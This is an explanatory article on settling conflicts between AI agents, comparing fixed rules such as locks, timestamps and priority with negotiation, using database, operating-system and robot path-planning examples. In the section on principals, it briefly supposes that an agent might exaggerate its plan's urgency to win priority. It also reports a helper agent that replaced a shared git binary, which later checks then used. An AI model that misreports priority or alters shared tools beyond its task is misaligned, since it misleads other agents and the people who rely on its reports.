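# Fixed Arbitration Rules and Negotiation for Resolving Conflicts Between AI Agents

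## What is a conflict between AI agents, and how can it be settled?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions that change something outside itself. Many of today's agents run on a language model and edit files, run commands or send messages; robots are agents too. Two agents are in conflict when their intended actions cannot both succeed or spoil each other's results. Wei and Chen (2026) observe that several agents routinely work in parallel on the same code, computer cluster or document, so such conflicts are now common. Broadly, there are two ways to settle them. People can choose a rule beforehand that determines which agent proceeds, waits or starts again, or the agents can negotiate once a conflict arises.

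### One conflict, settled twice

Qian, Fang and Li (2026) propose *MPAC*, a protocol for agents that belong to different people. They describe two engineers, Alice and Bob, who work on one web application. Alice's agent, which handles security, finds an error in how the application checks whether login tokens have expired. Fixing it means changing auth.py and auth_middleware.py. Bob's agent, which handles code quality, plans to remove duplicated code from the same two files and from models.py. Neither engineer can give orders to the other's agent. If both agents go ahead, at best someone gets an error message when trying to combine the two versions. Worse, one agent may silently overwrite the other's work, or the combined program may look correct but behave inconsistently.

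Suppose the team's rule is that an agent must claim every file it plans to change before touching any of them, and the earlier claim wins. Such a claim is a lock, a temporary right to use a resource that makes conflicting users wait. Alice's agent claims its two files, and Bob's agent, which asks for them a second later, waits until they are free. This rule settles the conflict without comparing the two jobs. If Bob's agent had asked first, the security error would have stayed in place until the tidying was finished, unless the team had also ranked security repairs above tidying.

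Some coding systems use rules of this sort. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes running sixteen copies of Anthropic's model Claude on one programming project. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control program git forced the later one to pick another task. According to *AgentRoom* (2026), commercial coding tools from Cursor, Anthropic and JetBrains have agents claim files in a similar way.

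Qian and colleagues instead had the agents settle the conflict by stating their positions. In their demonstration, each agent, again running on Claude, announced what it planned to change. A coordinating program compared the announcements, found the two shared files and asked each agent separately how to proceed. Alice's agent said that its repair was critical and should go first, and that Bob's agent could then build on the repaired code. Bob's agent said its work could wait. Alice's agent saved its changes. Bob's agent then tried to save work based on the old files, and the coordinator rejected it as out of date. Bob's agent read the new versions and redid its work on top of them.

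So even here, a fixed rule against saving over files that have changed since the agent read them caught a problem that the agreement had not prevented. The negotiation was also easy. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, and they don't mention Bob's agent losing anything by giving way.

### What separates a rule from a negotiation

A fixed arbitration rule is a procedure, chosen before a conflict arises, that determines which agents proceed, wait or start again. Negotiation is an exchange of proposals between agents during the conflict, which may or may not end in agreement. A rule's designers decide how to settle a whole class of conflicts, and applying the rule requires only a fact or two that a machine can read, such as the time of a claim or an agent's rank. Negotiating agents settle one conflict at a time and can consider anything they choose to tell each other, such as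 a deadline, an alternative or how much a delay would hurt, though this information may be false.

Negotiation can change the agents' planned actions, while a simple rule only picks among them. In an example from Qian and colleagues, agents for a father, a mother and a child plan a five-day trip. The father's agent wants to camp on days two and three, but the mother's agent wants a small hotel on day two. A first-come rule would only give day two to one parent. By negotiating, the agents settle on the hotel for day two and the tent for day three.

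The choice predates language models. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers two mobile robots on a collision course. The robots might appeal to a central traffic controller, or they might negotiate and agree, for example, that each will move a little to its right. Alternatively, everyone who programs a robot might agree beforehand that robots keep to the right, so that there are no head-on collisions to settle. Shoham and Tennenholtz preferred such conventions because, without them, the controller could be overwhelmed with requests and the robots might have to negotiate at every step. They still saw a role for controllers and negotiation, but wanted robots to need them less often.

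The two approaches overlap somewhat. Negotiations also have rules about who may speak, for how long, and what happens if there is no deal. Designers usually fix these rules in advance but leave the outcome open. A controller that applies a fixed ranking follows a fixed rule, even though it acts at the moment of conflict. When a person steps in and decides the case on its merits, that is escalation to a human, which belongs to neither approach.

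In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a test similar to Alice and Bob's situation, in which two agents receive separate requests to change the same code. In the "contradictory" tasks, the obvious ways of meeting the two requests conflict, but a single careful design could satisfy both. For instance, both requests might put a new option in the same position in a command, and the solution is to give each option its own position.

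With Claude Opus 4.8, one agent that held both requests succeeded in 62% of these tasks. Two agents that worked at the same time, unaware of each other, satisfied both requests in 16%. Letting them exchange messages raised this to 20%. Having them work one after the other, in an order the researchers had set, raised it to 54% and cost less than messaging. Six other combinations of coding software and model showed the same pattern, averaging 19% for unaware agents, 24% with messages and 60% with a fixed order.

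This is good evidence that the ability to talk is not enough to settle a conflict. In some failed runs, the agents agreed on a correct design and then each left it to the other to combine the code. It is weaker evidence for rules as such, because the fixed order not only decided who went first but also let the later agent see the earlier agent's finished work. The order also did not protect the earlier work, which the later agent overwrote in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks. Mediratta and colleagues also point out that taking turns is feasible for two agents but not for a hundred, because each would have to wait for the other ninety-nine.

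### Deadlock, livelock and starvation

Agents that share resources can get stuck in three well-known ways. In a deadlock, each agent waits for something that another holds. For example, Alice's agent has locked auth.py and is waiting for auth_middleware.py, while Bob's agent has locked auth_middleware.py and is waiting for auth.py. In a livelock, agents keep reacting to each other but none makes progress, as when two robots meet in a corridor and keep stepping aside in the same direction. In starvation, an agent is passed over indefinitely while others proceed. This would happen to Bob's agent if security repairs always went first and a new one always arrived before its turn came.

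A rule can cause deadlock as easily as having no rule. Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that simple traffic rules, such as giving way to the robot on the right, soon lead to deadlock. For example, if four robots arrive at a crossing together, each has another on its right, so all four wait.

Real cases often don't fit the definitions neatly. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that coding agents at the software company Cursor held locks too long or forgot to release them, so twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. A lock that is never released can leave agents waiting permanently, even without a circle of agents waiting for one another. When Cursor replaced the locks with a check for changes at the moment of writing, the agents began to avoid hard tasks in favour of small, safe edits, and work went on for long periods without progress. This looks much like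 livelock from outside, but Lin attributes it to no agent taking responsibility for the difficult parts.

### Five kinds of conflict

Alice's and Bob's agents are trying to change the same files, so their conflict is easy to spot, but other conflicts are harder to see. The most useful classification comes from telecommunications, where agents increasingly adjust networks without waiting for an engineer. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of conflict. *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for a meeting in Vienna, adds where each kind is mostly discovered.

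| Kind | Example | Usual remedy | Mostly comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | One agent must keep a radio cell's data rate below 5 megabits per second; another must keep it above 8 | Refuse a request, return it to its owner, or apply a priority | On inspection |
| Soft contradiction | One agent must guarantee a minimum of bandwidth; another must stay under a cost limit | Balance the aims, negotiate, or set a price | In operation |
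| Ordering conflict | Two agents change the same device, and the result depends on which goes first | Put the changes in sequence | On inspection |
| Clash of effects | One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage; a power-saving feature undoes the gain | Simulate beforehand, check afterwards | In operation |
| Clash with standing policy | An agent's new policy contradicts one already set in the network's controller | Apply an order of precedence, or restate the old setting as a goal | On inspection |

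The column of remedies already says something about rules and negotiation. Precedence and sequencing suit conflicts in which one side must simply yield or wait. Negotiation suits soft contradictions, where each side can give up a little. With a standing policy there is nobody to negotiate with, unless someone first turns the old setting into a goal that an agent can represent. (Janz and colleagues advise combining several mechanisms rather than choosing one.)

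Janz and colleagues think, however, that the last column usually matters more than the first for choosing a mechanism. Some conflicts can be found by comparing the agents' goals and plans, but others emerge only when the system tries to carry out all the plans together. In their example, a mobile network is enlarging the capacity reserved for one service. One program has already taken radio capacity from a neighbouring service, within a fraction of a second. A second program is still adjusting the routes, which takes seconds to minutes, while a third is already admitting users up to the new limit. Each program works correctly, but the neighbouring service misses its targets, and comparing the individual requests would not have revealed the conflict.

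Janz and colleagues judge that emergent conflicts of this sort dominate live operation, but they give no count. Mediratta and colleagues measured failures in "complementary" coding tasks, where two agents' pieces must fit together. In 53% of the failures, git merged the pieces without reporting a conflict, but the program then failed because the agents had chosen different names, calling conventions or data formats. Such conflicts limit both fixed rules and negotiation, because a lock on a file does nothing when the agents edit different files, and agents do not negotiate over a clash that none of them has noticed.

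The classification has no official standing. It appears in an internet-draft, a work-in-progress proposal that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. The IETF's page lists the draft as an individual submission of 10 June 2026, still in its original version, which expires on 12 December 2026. Its examples come from networks, and five kinds may not be the right number elsewhere.

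### Whose agents are they?

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Agents that share a principal can still get in each other's way. Anthropic's coding tool lets one user run a team of agents, and the manual for this feature, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, warns that two agents editing the same file will overwrite each other's work and advises giving each agent different files. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a case in which one helper agent replaced the copy of git that the whole system used, and later checks in the same run used the altered program. These conflicts were accidental, since the agents lacked information about each other and had nothing obvious to gain from hiding their plans. If the agents cannot resolve such a conflict themselves, their common principal can decide.

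But Qian and colleagues note that when agents have separate principals, no single person has authority over all of them, the agents may have different goals and safety policies, and some may have an incentive to misreport the facts. In their protocol, an agent states the priority of its own plan. If Bob's bonus depends on finishing the tidying this week, his agent has a reason to call the work urgent, and Alice's agent has no simple way to check. This incentive arises mainly between agents with separate principals, though an agent rewarded only for its own task might also exaggerate to an agent with the same principal.

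Kraus (1997) separated several questions about a system of agents, including whether the agents work towards a common goal or each for its own benefit, and whether their designers can agree on regulations in advance. Designers tend to find it harder to agree when their agents have competing interests. A company can quickly impose a locking rule on all its own agents, but two competing companies must first agree on one. If they fail, their agents have to negotiate in the setting where they have the most reason to mislead each other.

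### Four tests

Which approach is better depends on the criteria used to judge it. The main ones include whether agents get stuck through deadlock, livelock or starvation, how much time and work a settlement takes, and how easily agents can manipulate it. The time and work include waiting, messages and any finished work that an agent has to throw away. Under a first-come rule, Bob's agent gains nothing by lying about urgency, but agents do gain by claiming files early, including files they may never need.

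The remaining test is human control, meaning whether people can predict how a conflict will end, find out afterwards why it ended that way, and overrule the result. Meeting this test can make the others harder to meet. Under the protocol of Qian and colleagues, the coordinator blocks further changes to the disputed files if nobody authorized to resolve the conflict does so within a set time. This prevents either agent from proceeding without a decision, but it also delays Alice's security repair.

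## How do fixed rules settle conflicts between computer programs?

The best-understood fixed arbitration rules come from databases and operating systems, where programs have shared data and machines for more than half a century. These programs cannot bargain, so when two of them conflict, the system can only make one wait or restart. The rules differ mainly in which program has to wait or restart, and when.

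### The lost update

Lecture slides from the University at Buffalo give a small example. Three bank accounts, a, b and c, hold 100, 200 and 300. Two programs each raise the balance of b by 10%. One pays for the increase out of a, the other out of c. If they run one after the other, b goes from 200 to 220 and then to 242. Suppose they run at the same time:

1. Program 1 reads b and finds 200.
2. Program 2 reads b and finds 200.
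3. Program 2 writes 220 to b.
4. Program 1 writes 220 to b.
5. Program 1 withdraws 20 from a, and program 2 withdraws 20 from c.

Account b ends at 220, as if only one increase had happened. The three accounts held 600 at the start and now hold 580, although both programs calculated correctly. This error is called a lost update. A program that only reads can also get a wrong result. If one program moves 100 from a to b while another adds up all the accounts, the second may read a after the withdrawal but b before the deposit, and report a total of 500.

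To prevent this, the system has to identify which steps belong together. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that should take effect as one unit. *The Problem*, the opening chapter of Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman's *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems*, uses a bank transfer as its example. The program reads the first account's balance and aborts, changing nothing, if there is too little money. Otherwise it subtracts the amount from that account, adds it to the other and commits, which makes both changes permanent. Between the subtraction and the addition, the money is in neither account, so it makes no sense to check the total after every step.

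### Which mixtures of steps are safe?

Running transactions one at a time would be safe but slow. In *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System*, Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976) worked out when steps from different transactions can safely be mixed. They required the mixture to be serialisable, meaning that its result matches that of running the transactions one after another in some order.

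In one example, two numbers, A and B, must always be equal. Transaction T1 adds 100 to A and then to B, while T2 doubles A and then B. If both numbers start at 50, running T1 first gives 300 and 300, and running T2 first gives 200 and 200. Both results are acceptable because A still equals B. But if T2 runs between the two steps of T1, A ends at 300 and B at 200.

Serialisability therefore protects the data without determining whose request comes first. Eswaran and colleagues point out that an airline's booking system can meet the standard even if it assigns passengers different seats on different runs, as long as it never sells a seat twice. If the order matters, as it did for Alice's security repair, someone has to add a priority.

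A precedence graph shows whether a mixture is serialisable. It has a dot for each transaction. Two steps conflict if they touch the same item and at least one of them writes to it. For each conflicting pair, an arrow runs from the transaction that acted earlier to the one that acted later. In the bad run above, T1 changed A before T2 did, and T2 changed B before T1 did, so arrows run in both directions. Each transaction would have to come before the other, so no order fits. As Ramakrishnan and Gehrke write in *Concurrency Control*, "the cycle in the graph reveals the problem". If there is no cycle, the transactions can be listed so that every arrow points forward, and running them one at a time in that order would have given the same result.

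The lost update also has a cycle, because program 1 read b before program 2 wrote to it, and program 2 wrote to b before program 1 did.

### Two-phase locking

One way to avoid cycles is to give each transaction its own part of the data, much as Anthropic's manual advises giving each agent its own files. Eswaran and colleagues rejected this because it is usually impossible to tell beforehand which data a transaction will use, and instead let transactions lock items as they go.

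Locking each item only while a transaction is using it isn't enough. Suppose A and B both start at 50. T1 locks A, adds 100 and releases it. Before T1 locks B, T2 locks both numbers, doubles them and releases them. T1 then locks B and adds 100. Both transactions held the lock on every item they used, yet A is 300 and B is 200, because T2 ran after T1 released A and before it locked B.

Two-phase locking closes this gap. A transaction may acquire locks in a growing phase, but once it has released any lock it may not acquire another. The same two transactions now run as follows:

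1. T1 locks A and adds 100.
2. T2 requests A and has to wait.
3. T1, still holding A, locks B and adds 100.
4. T1 releases both locks.
5. T2 locks A and B, doubles them and releases them.

Both numbers end at 300. (Real systems also distinguish read locks, which several transactions can hold on one item, from write locks, which exclude everyone else.)

The proof that this always works depends on when each transaction first releases a lock. If the precedence graph has an arrow from T1 to T2, T1 released some item before T2 locked it. T2 was still acquiring locks at that point, so it had not yet released any. T1's first release therefore came before T2's. Every arrow leads to a transaction with a later first release, so no path of arrows can return to where it began.

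Eswaran and colleagues also showed that for any transaction that breaks the rule, there is another that obeys it, and the two can produce an inconsistent result if they run together with unlucky timing. A program may be able to release locks early without errors if its designers know everything else that will run beside it, but otherwise it has to follow the rule.

Most databases are stricter still and hold all of a transaction's locks until it ends. *Two Phase Locking*, another chapter of the textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, gives two reasons. The system usually can't determine before then that a transaction will need no more locks. And if a transaction changes an item, releases its lock and then aborts, other transactions may already have used the value that the system has to undo.

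A lock also needs a rule for which waiting program gets it next. If new readers may always join those already reading, a steady stream of them can keep a writer waiting forever. Serving requests in order of arrival prevents this, but it makes some readers wait when they could have read immediately.

### Four conditions for deadlock

Two-phase locking keeps the data correct, but it can cause a deadlock. In the example of the two 10% increases, each program gets a read lock on b, reads 200 and then requests a write lock. Neither can get it while the other holds its read lock, and neither may release its read lock first, because a program that has released a lock cannot acquire another. The rule prevents the lost update, but both programs are left waiting for each other. According to *Two Phase Locking*, this often happens when transactions scan many items and then change a few of them.

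In *System Deadlocks*, Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971) list four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur, so a designer can prevent deadlock by making sure one of them never holds. For three of the conditions, the paper gives remedies credited to Havender, who had described how IBM's OS/360 operating system dealt with deadlock.

| Condition | How to remove it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
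| Mutual exclusion: only one program can use the resource at a time | Let programs share it | Impossible for a file that one of them is changing |
| Wait for: programs keep what they have while waiting for more | Make each program request everything at once | Resources may sit unused for long periods |
| No preemption: nothing can take a resource from its holder | Make a program that meets a refusal give up what it holds and ask again | Practical only if the system can save and restore the work cheaply |
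| Circular wait: each program waits for something the next one holds | Make all programs request resources in one fixed order | Programs must follow that order even when it does not suit their work |

Requesting everything at once is hard because what a program needs may depend on data it has not yet read. *Two Phase Locking* gives the example of a program that reads x, then reads y if x is positive and z if it is not. The program has to lock all three, though it will use only two.

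A fixed order prevents deadlock if every resource has a number and a program may request only resources numbered higher than any it already holds. In a deadlock, programs form a circle in which each waits for a resource held by the next. Under this rule, the resource each program waits for has a higher number than any it holds, so the numbers would have to rise at every step around the circle and still return to the first one, which is impossible. Alice's and Bob's agents would have avoided their deadlock if both had claimed auth.py before auth_middleware.py, because the second agent would have waited for auth.py without holding the other file.

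The guarantee covers only requests that follow the order. OS/360 acquired storage, devices and data for each job step in a fixed sequence, but Coffman and colleagues note that programs could also request resources through a separate facility and create a circular wait that way.

A system can instead let deadlocks happen and then break them. It keeps a graph of which transaction is waiting for which, looks for cycles, and aborts one transaction in each cycle. *Two Phase Locking* recommends choosing the transaction that is least disruptive to abort, considering how much work it has done and how much remains. The system should also consider how often it has aborted each transaction, or it may abort the same one every time. A cruder method is to abort any transaction that has waited too long. This will sometimes abort a transaction that was only waiting for a slow one, which wastes work but does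 not harm the data.

### Wait-die and wound-wait

Two other rules prevent deadlock without a graph of who is waiting for whom and without an order of resources. They rank the transactions by age. Each receives a timestamp when it starts, and the older of two transactions has priority. Course notes from UC Berkeley (2022) set out both rules, which look like this for two transactions with timestamps 5 and 9:

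| Event | Wait-die | Wound-wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 requests a lock that 9 holds | 5 waits | 9 aborts and 5 gets the lock |
| 9 requests a lock that 5 holds | 9 aborts | 9 waits |

Under both rules, only the younger transaction has to abort. Under wait-die, a transaction can wait only for a younger one, so timestamps rise along any chain of waiting transactions and the chain can't form a loop. Under wound-wait, a transaction can wait only for an older one, so timestamps fall along the chain and it can't form a loop either. The argument is the same as for numbered resources, except that the numbers are attached to the transactions.

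A transaction that restarts must keep its original timestamp, or it may never finish. Suppose transaction 9 aborts and restarts with timestamp 14. It is then younger than transactions 10 to 13, any of which may force it to abort again, and the same can happen each time it gets a new timestamp. If it keeps timestamp 9, the older transactions finish one by one, and every new transaction is younger. Eventually it becomes the oldest transaction in the system, which neither rule aborts.

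Both rules abort transactions that were in no danger of deadlock. Under wait-die, transaction 9 aborts if it requests a lock that 5 holds, even if 5 needs nothing from 9. It may then restart, find that 5 still holds the lock, and abort again. Wound-wait avoids this repetition because 9 waits for the lock after it restarts. But wound-wait can destroy more work, since an older transaction can force a younger one to abort just before it finishes. Under wait-die, a transaction that has all its locks will not be aborted this way.

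### Checking at the end

If conflicts are rare, most locking is wasted effort. In *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, Kung and Robinson (1981) imagine two programs that each use one item at a time, chosen at random from *n* items. A lock would matter in only about one of every *n* transactions. They therefore propose doing without locks, an approach known as optimistic concurrency control.

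A transaction now has three phases. In the read phase, it reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies. In the validation phase, the system checks whether any transaction that committed in the meantime wrote to an item this one read. If none did, the system replaces the originals with the private copies in the write phase. Otherwise, it discards the copies and restarts the transaction.

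With the two 10% increases, both programs read 200 and prepare to write 220. Program 2 finishes first and passes validation. Program 1 fails validation because b has changed since Program 1 read it, so it starts again, reads 220 and writes 242. The coordinator that rejected the out-of-date save by Bob's agent made the same type of check.

Kung and Robinson estimated that when two programs add entries at the same time to a database index with 10,000 pages at its lowest level, the chance that one insertion forces the other to restart is below 0.0007. The method is even better suited to systems in which most transactions only read data. Kung and Robinson did not claim that it suits every database, and they left open what to do when conflicts are rare but still too frequent for the method to work well.

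Because no transaction waits for a lock, there is no deadlock, but a transaction may repeatedly fail validation. Long transactions are the most likely to fail this way, because shorter ones have more time to change something the long transaction has read. The system also keeps only a limited record of past writes, so a transaction that runs until part of the record it needs is gone will fail even if nothing conflicted with it.

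In the simplest version of the method, transactions go through validation one at a time, so a transaction fails validation only if another has committed. Work gets done, but a long transaction may starve, meaning that it keeps failing and never commits. Kung and Robinson also describe a faster version in which several transactions go through validation at once, so a transaction can fail because it conflicts with another that is itself about to fail. With bad enough timing, two transactions could keep cancelling each other without either committing, which is called livelock.

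They handle starvation by counting how often a transaction fails. When it has failed too often, the system lets it run once more while preventing all others from committing, which amounts to locking the whole database. The two methods thus borrow from each other, since optimistic control can use a lock to end the starvation it causes, and a locking system can restart a transaction to break a deadlock.

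### When priorities and locks collide

Computers that control machinery often rank their jobs by urgency, and an urgent job can interrupt a less urgent one at any time. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990), in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*, showed how locks can turn this ranking upside down. Suppose there are three jobs of high, medium and low priority:

1. The low job locks some shared data.
2. The high job interrupts it, requests the same data and has to wait.
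3. The medium job, which does not need the data, becomes ready and interrupts the low job.
4. The low job cannot release the lock until the medium job is done.

The high-priority job is now waiting for the medium-priority one, even though the two don't conflict. If more medium-priority jobs keep arriving, it may wait indefinitely. This is called priority inversion. Forbidding interruptions whenever a job holds a lock could prevent this, but then a low-priority job with a long task would hold up urgent jobs that don't even use its data.

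Under priority inheritance, a job that blocks a more urgent one temporarily runs at the urgent job's priority. In the example, the low job would run at high priority until it released the lock, so the medium job could not interrupt it and the high job would wait only for the low job to finish with the data. Sha and colleagues used this to limit the total wait. If three less urgent jobs and four locks can block a job, it waits for at most three stretches of locked work. Two jobs can still deadlock by locking two items in opposite orders. A stricter version, the priority ceiling protocol, prevents this and limits the wait to a single stretch.

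The basic rule, as Sha and colleagues wrote it, has a flaw. When a job releases a lock, it returns to the priority it had when it acquired that lock. Suppose the low-priority job holds one lock and acquires a second, and the high-priority job then has to wait for the first. When the low-priority job releases the second lock, it drops back to low priority although the high-priority job is still waiting, so the medium-priority job can interrupt it again. The low-priority job should instead keep the highest priority among the jobs it still blocks.

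The best-known case of priority inversion happened on NASA's Pathfinder spacecraft, whose computer began to reset itself within days of landing on Mars on 4 July 1997. Jones (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*, passed on an explanation he had heard in a conference talk. Glenn Reeves, who had led the spacecraft's software team, replied with a corrected and more detailed account.

The computer exchanged data with the spacecraft's instruments eight times a second. One high-priority task distributed the incoming data, and the task that prepared the next exchange checked that the distribution had finished. On the days the computer reset, a low-priority task for the weather instrument acquired a lock inside the operating system, and several medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it had finished releasing the lock. The distribution task needed the same lock, so it had to wait. The checking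 task then found the distribution unfinished, treated this as a failure and reset the computer.

According to Reeves, the data already collected survived the resets, contrary to Jones's report, but the rest of the day's activities had to wait until the next day. Reeves also denied Jones's report that an engineer had chosen to leave priority inheritance off to save time, saying, "We just missed it." The lock belonged to part of the commercial operating system VxWorks, whose makers had left inheritance off by default for speed.

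*Priority Inversion* (Reeves, 1999) describes the repair. The engineers ran the same activities on Earth with a detailed recorder switched on, and in less than 18 hours they had reproduced the fault and identified the likely fix. They could not easily switch on inheritance for that one lock because the setting applied to all locks of the same type, so they asked the makers of VxWorks to analyse the side effects and tested extensively before changing the software on Mars. Earlier tests had missed the cause because the fault appeared only when the weather instrument was collecting data and the medium-priority tasks were very busy, and the mission returned more data than anyone had planned for. The engineers had seen a reset before landing but could not reproduce it.

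Pathfinder shows that rules can work separately but fail when combined. The lock protected its data, and the ranking let more urgent tasks run first.

### What the guarantees assume

The proofs above are sound, apart from the slip over nested locks, but they hold only under certain conditions. Eswaran and colleagues assume that each transaction would leave the data consistent if it ran alone. If T1 added 100 to A but left B unchanged by mistake, no locking rule would correct the error.

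Locking also works best when transactions are short. Two-phase locking sets no limit on how long a transaction may hold a lock. In the airline and banking systems that *Two Phase Locking* describes, a transaction does little computing for each item, and setting a lock should take no more than several hundred machine instructions. The wait for such a transaction is negligible, but an agent driven by a language model may hold a lock for hours.

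Restarts also have to waste little computation, because wait-die, wound-wait, deadlock detection and optimistic control all throw away work that a program has already done. Coffman and colleagues observe that taking a processor away from a program carries a small penalty, because the system only has to save a few numbers and restore them later. The penalty may be much higher for a magnetic tape, and they suggest treating it as infinite where a program would lose its progress.

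A restart is also safe only if the system can undo the program's changes. Databases keep a log of changes for this purpose, and optimistic control works on private copies until the program finishes. Neither method can recall an email or a payment that has already been sent. An agent that sends a message halfway through its task and then restarts may send it twice.

Finally, every program has to obey the protocol. Coffman and colleagues distinguish systems that make it impossible for a program to break the rules from systems that rely on programmers to follow a convention. Databases mostly enforce the rules, because a program can reach the data only through software that sets the locks. When coding agents claim tasks by writing text files into a shared folder, as in Carlini's project, this is closer to a convention, because the text file does not by itself stop another agent from changing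 the same code.

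## How do robots decide which one gives way?

Robots settle many conflicts over space with ranks and reservations, much as databases settle conflicts between transactions. But the robot that gives way also needs somewhere to go. A database can undo a transaction and restart it, while a robot halfway down a corridor can only drive back, and another robot may already be behind it.

Researchers study a simplified version of this problem called multi-agent path finding. The floor is a network of cells, and in each time step every robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Two robots collide if they are in the same cell at the same time or swap cells in one step, but a robot may enter a cell just as another leaves it. A solution brings every robot from its start to its goal without a collision. Researchers often define the best solution as the one with the lowest sum of arrival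 times. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large fleet.

### Planning in order of rank

Prioritised planning is a fast and simple method in which every robot has a rank. The highest-ranked robot plans the shortest path to its goal as if it were alone. Each lower-ranked robot then plans the shortest path that avoids collisions with the robots ranked above it, whose paths are already chosen. *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2018) traces the method to Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez (1987).

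The choice of ranking can determine whether the method finds any solution. Ma and colleagues give an example with a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and a bay beside cell 3 where a robot can pull in. Robot A must go from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot B from cell 3 to cell 2. If A plans first, it drives straight through and arrives in step 4. B pulls into the bay in step 1, waits there while A passes through cell 3, and reaches cell 2 in step 4. If B plans first, it moves to cell 2 and stays there, so A can never get out of cell 1. (The path printed for B in the paper leaves out the wait in the bay, which would put both robots in cell 3 in step 2.)

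Sometimes every ranking fails. Suppose A is in cell 1 of the same corridor, B is in cell 2, and they have to change places. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) describes a similar case. If A plans first, it moves to cell 2 and stays there, so B can back away to cell 3 but can never reach cell 1. If B plans first, it moves to cell 1 immediately, and A can neither stay there nor swap with it. Yet a plan made for both robots together needs only five steps:

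| Step | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
| 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
| 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
| 3 | Bay | Cell 3 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | Cell 2 |
| 5 | Cell 2 | Cell 1 |

B backs away to let A out, and A then drives past its own goal into the bay to let B through. Each robot gives way once. Prioritised planning can't produce this plan because the top-ranked robot never gives way.

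Even when a ranking works, it may delay the robots. In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, two robots cross paths twice. In the best plan, one goes first at the first crossing and the other at the second, and the arrival times of all the robots add up to 48. With any fixed ranking, the total is at least 49.

Designers accept these failures because planning for one robot at a time is much faster than searching all the robots' possible moves together. They can also lay out the floor to prevent them. Ma and colleagues proved that any ranking works if every robot can wait indefinitely at its start and at its goal without blocking another robot. In the worst case, each robot waits at its start until all higher-ranked robots have arrived.

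### Branching on collisions

Conflict-based search does without ranks. A single program plans for all the robots as follows:

1. It finds each robot's shortest path, ignoring the other robots.
2. It looks for a collision, for example A and B both being in cell 3 at step 2.
3. It creates two branches. In one, A may not be in cell 3 at step 2, and in the other, B may not. In each branch, it replans only the path of the robot with the new restriction.
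4. It continues with whichever branch has the lowest sum of arrival times, and stops when that branch has no collisions.

Each restriction covers only one place at one moment, so A can give way at one point and B at another, as in the table. Adding a restriction never makes the paths shorter. The first plan without collisions is therefore the best, since the paths in every other branch are already at least as long. *Multi-Goal Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery* (2022) describes conflict-based search as complete and optimal, and prioritised planning as neither.

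The drawback is the number of branches. When A and B have to swap places, the program might first forbid A to move to cell 2 in step 1. A then waits in cell 1, where it collides with B, and the program has to branch again. *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) notes that even the best exact methods struggle to plan for a few hundred robots in a realistic time.

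Ma and colleagues proposed a compromise called priority-based search, which looks for a good ranking instead of starting with one. When the paths of A and B collide, the program tries ranking A above B and, if necessary, B above A. In their tests, this gave nearly optimal plans for more than a hundred robots. It planned for six hundred in less than a minute on maps where every robot could wait out of the way. But it cannot make A and B swap places in the corridor, because no ranking of the two robots makes that possible.

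Robots can also negotiate their ranking. Okumura and colleagues mention an earlier method in which robots that get in each other's way try every possible ranking. It allows at most three robots to negotiate at once while the others wait. The number of possible rankings grows from six for three robots to more than 3.6 million for ten.

### Pushing other robots aside

Okumura and colleagues designed priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT) for warehouses where hundreds of robots receive new goals all day and there may not be room for all of them to wait out of the way. PIBT plans only one step at a time.

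A robot's rank rises by one in every step in which it is not at its goal, and drops to the bottom when it gets there. The robot that has gone longest without reaching a goal therefore has the highest rank, much as wait-die favours the oldest transaction. In each step, the robots choose their next cells as follows:

1. The highest-ranked robot that has not yet chosen picks the cell nearest its goal, out of its own cell and the neighbouring ones. It may not pick a cell that another robot has already reserved.
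2. If a robot that has not yet chosen is in that cell, that robot inherits the higher rank and must choose next. It may not swap places with the robot that is pushing it, but it may push other robots in turn.
3. If a pushed robot has nowhere to go, it stays put, and the robot that pushed it has to try its next-best cell.
4. Once every robot has a cell, they all move, and the procedure starts again.

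Priority inheritance solves the same problem here as it did for jobs with locks in the previous section. Without it, a medium-ranked robot could claim a low-ranked robot's only way out, leaving the low-ranked robot unable to clear the way for a high-ranked one.

Okumura and colleagues proved that every robot eventually reaches its goal if every two neighbouring cells on the map lie on a loop. When the top-ranked robot pushes another robot out of the next cell on a loop, the pushed robots can move up to fill any gap in the loop. If the loop is full, the last robot can move into the cell that the top-ranked robot is leaving. The push therefore always succeeds, and the top-ranked robot gets closer to its goal with every step. When it arrives, its rank drops and another robot becomes top-ranked.

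This also guarantees that each of *n* robots reaches its goal at least once within *d* × *n* steps, if no two cells are more than *d* steps apart. For 100 robots on a map where *d* is 50, the limit is 5,000 steps. No robot can starve, which a fixed ranking cannot guarantee.

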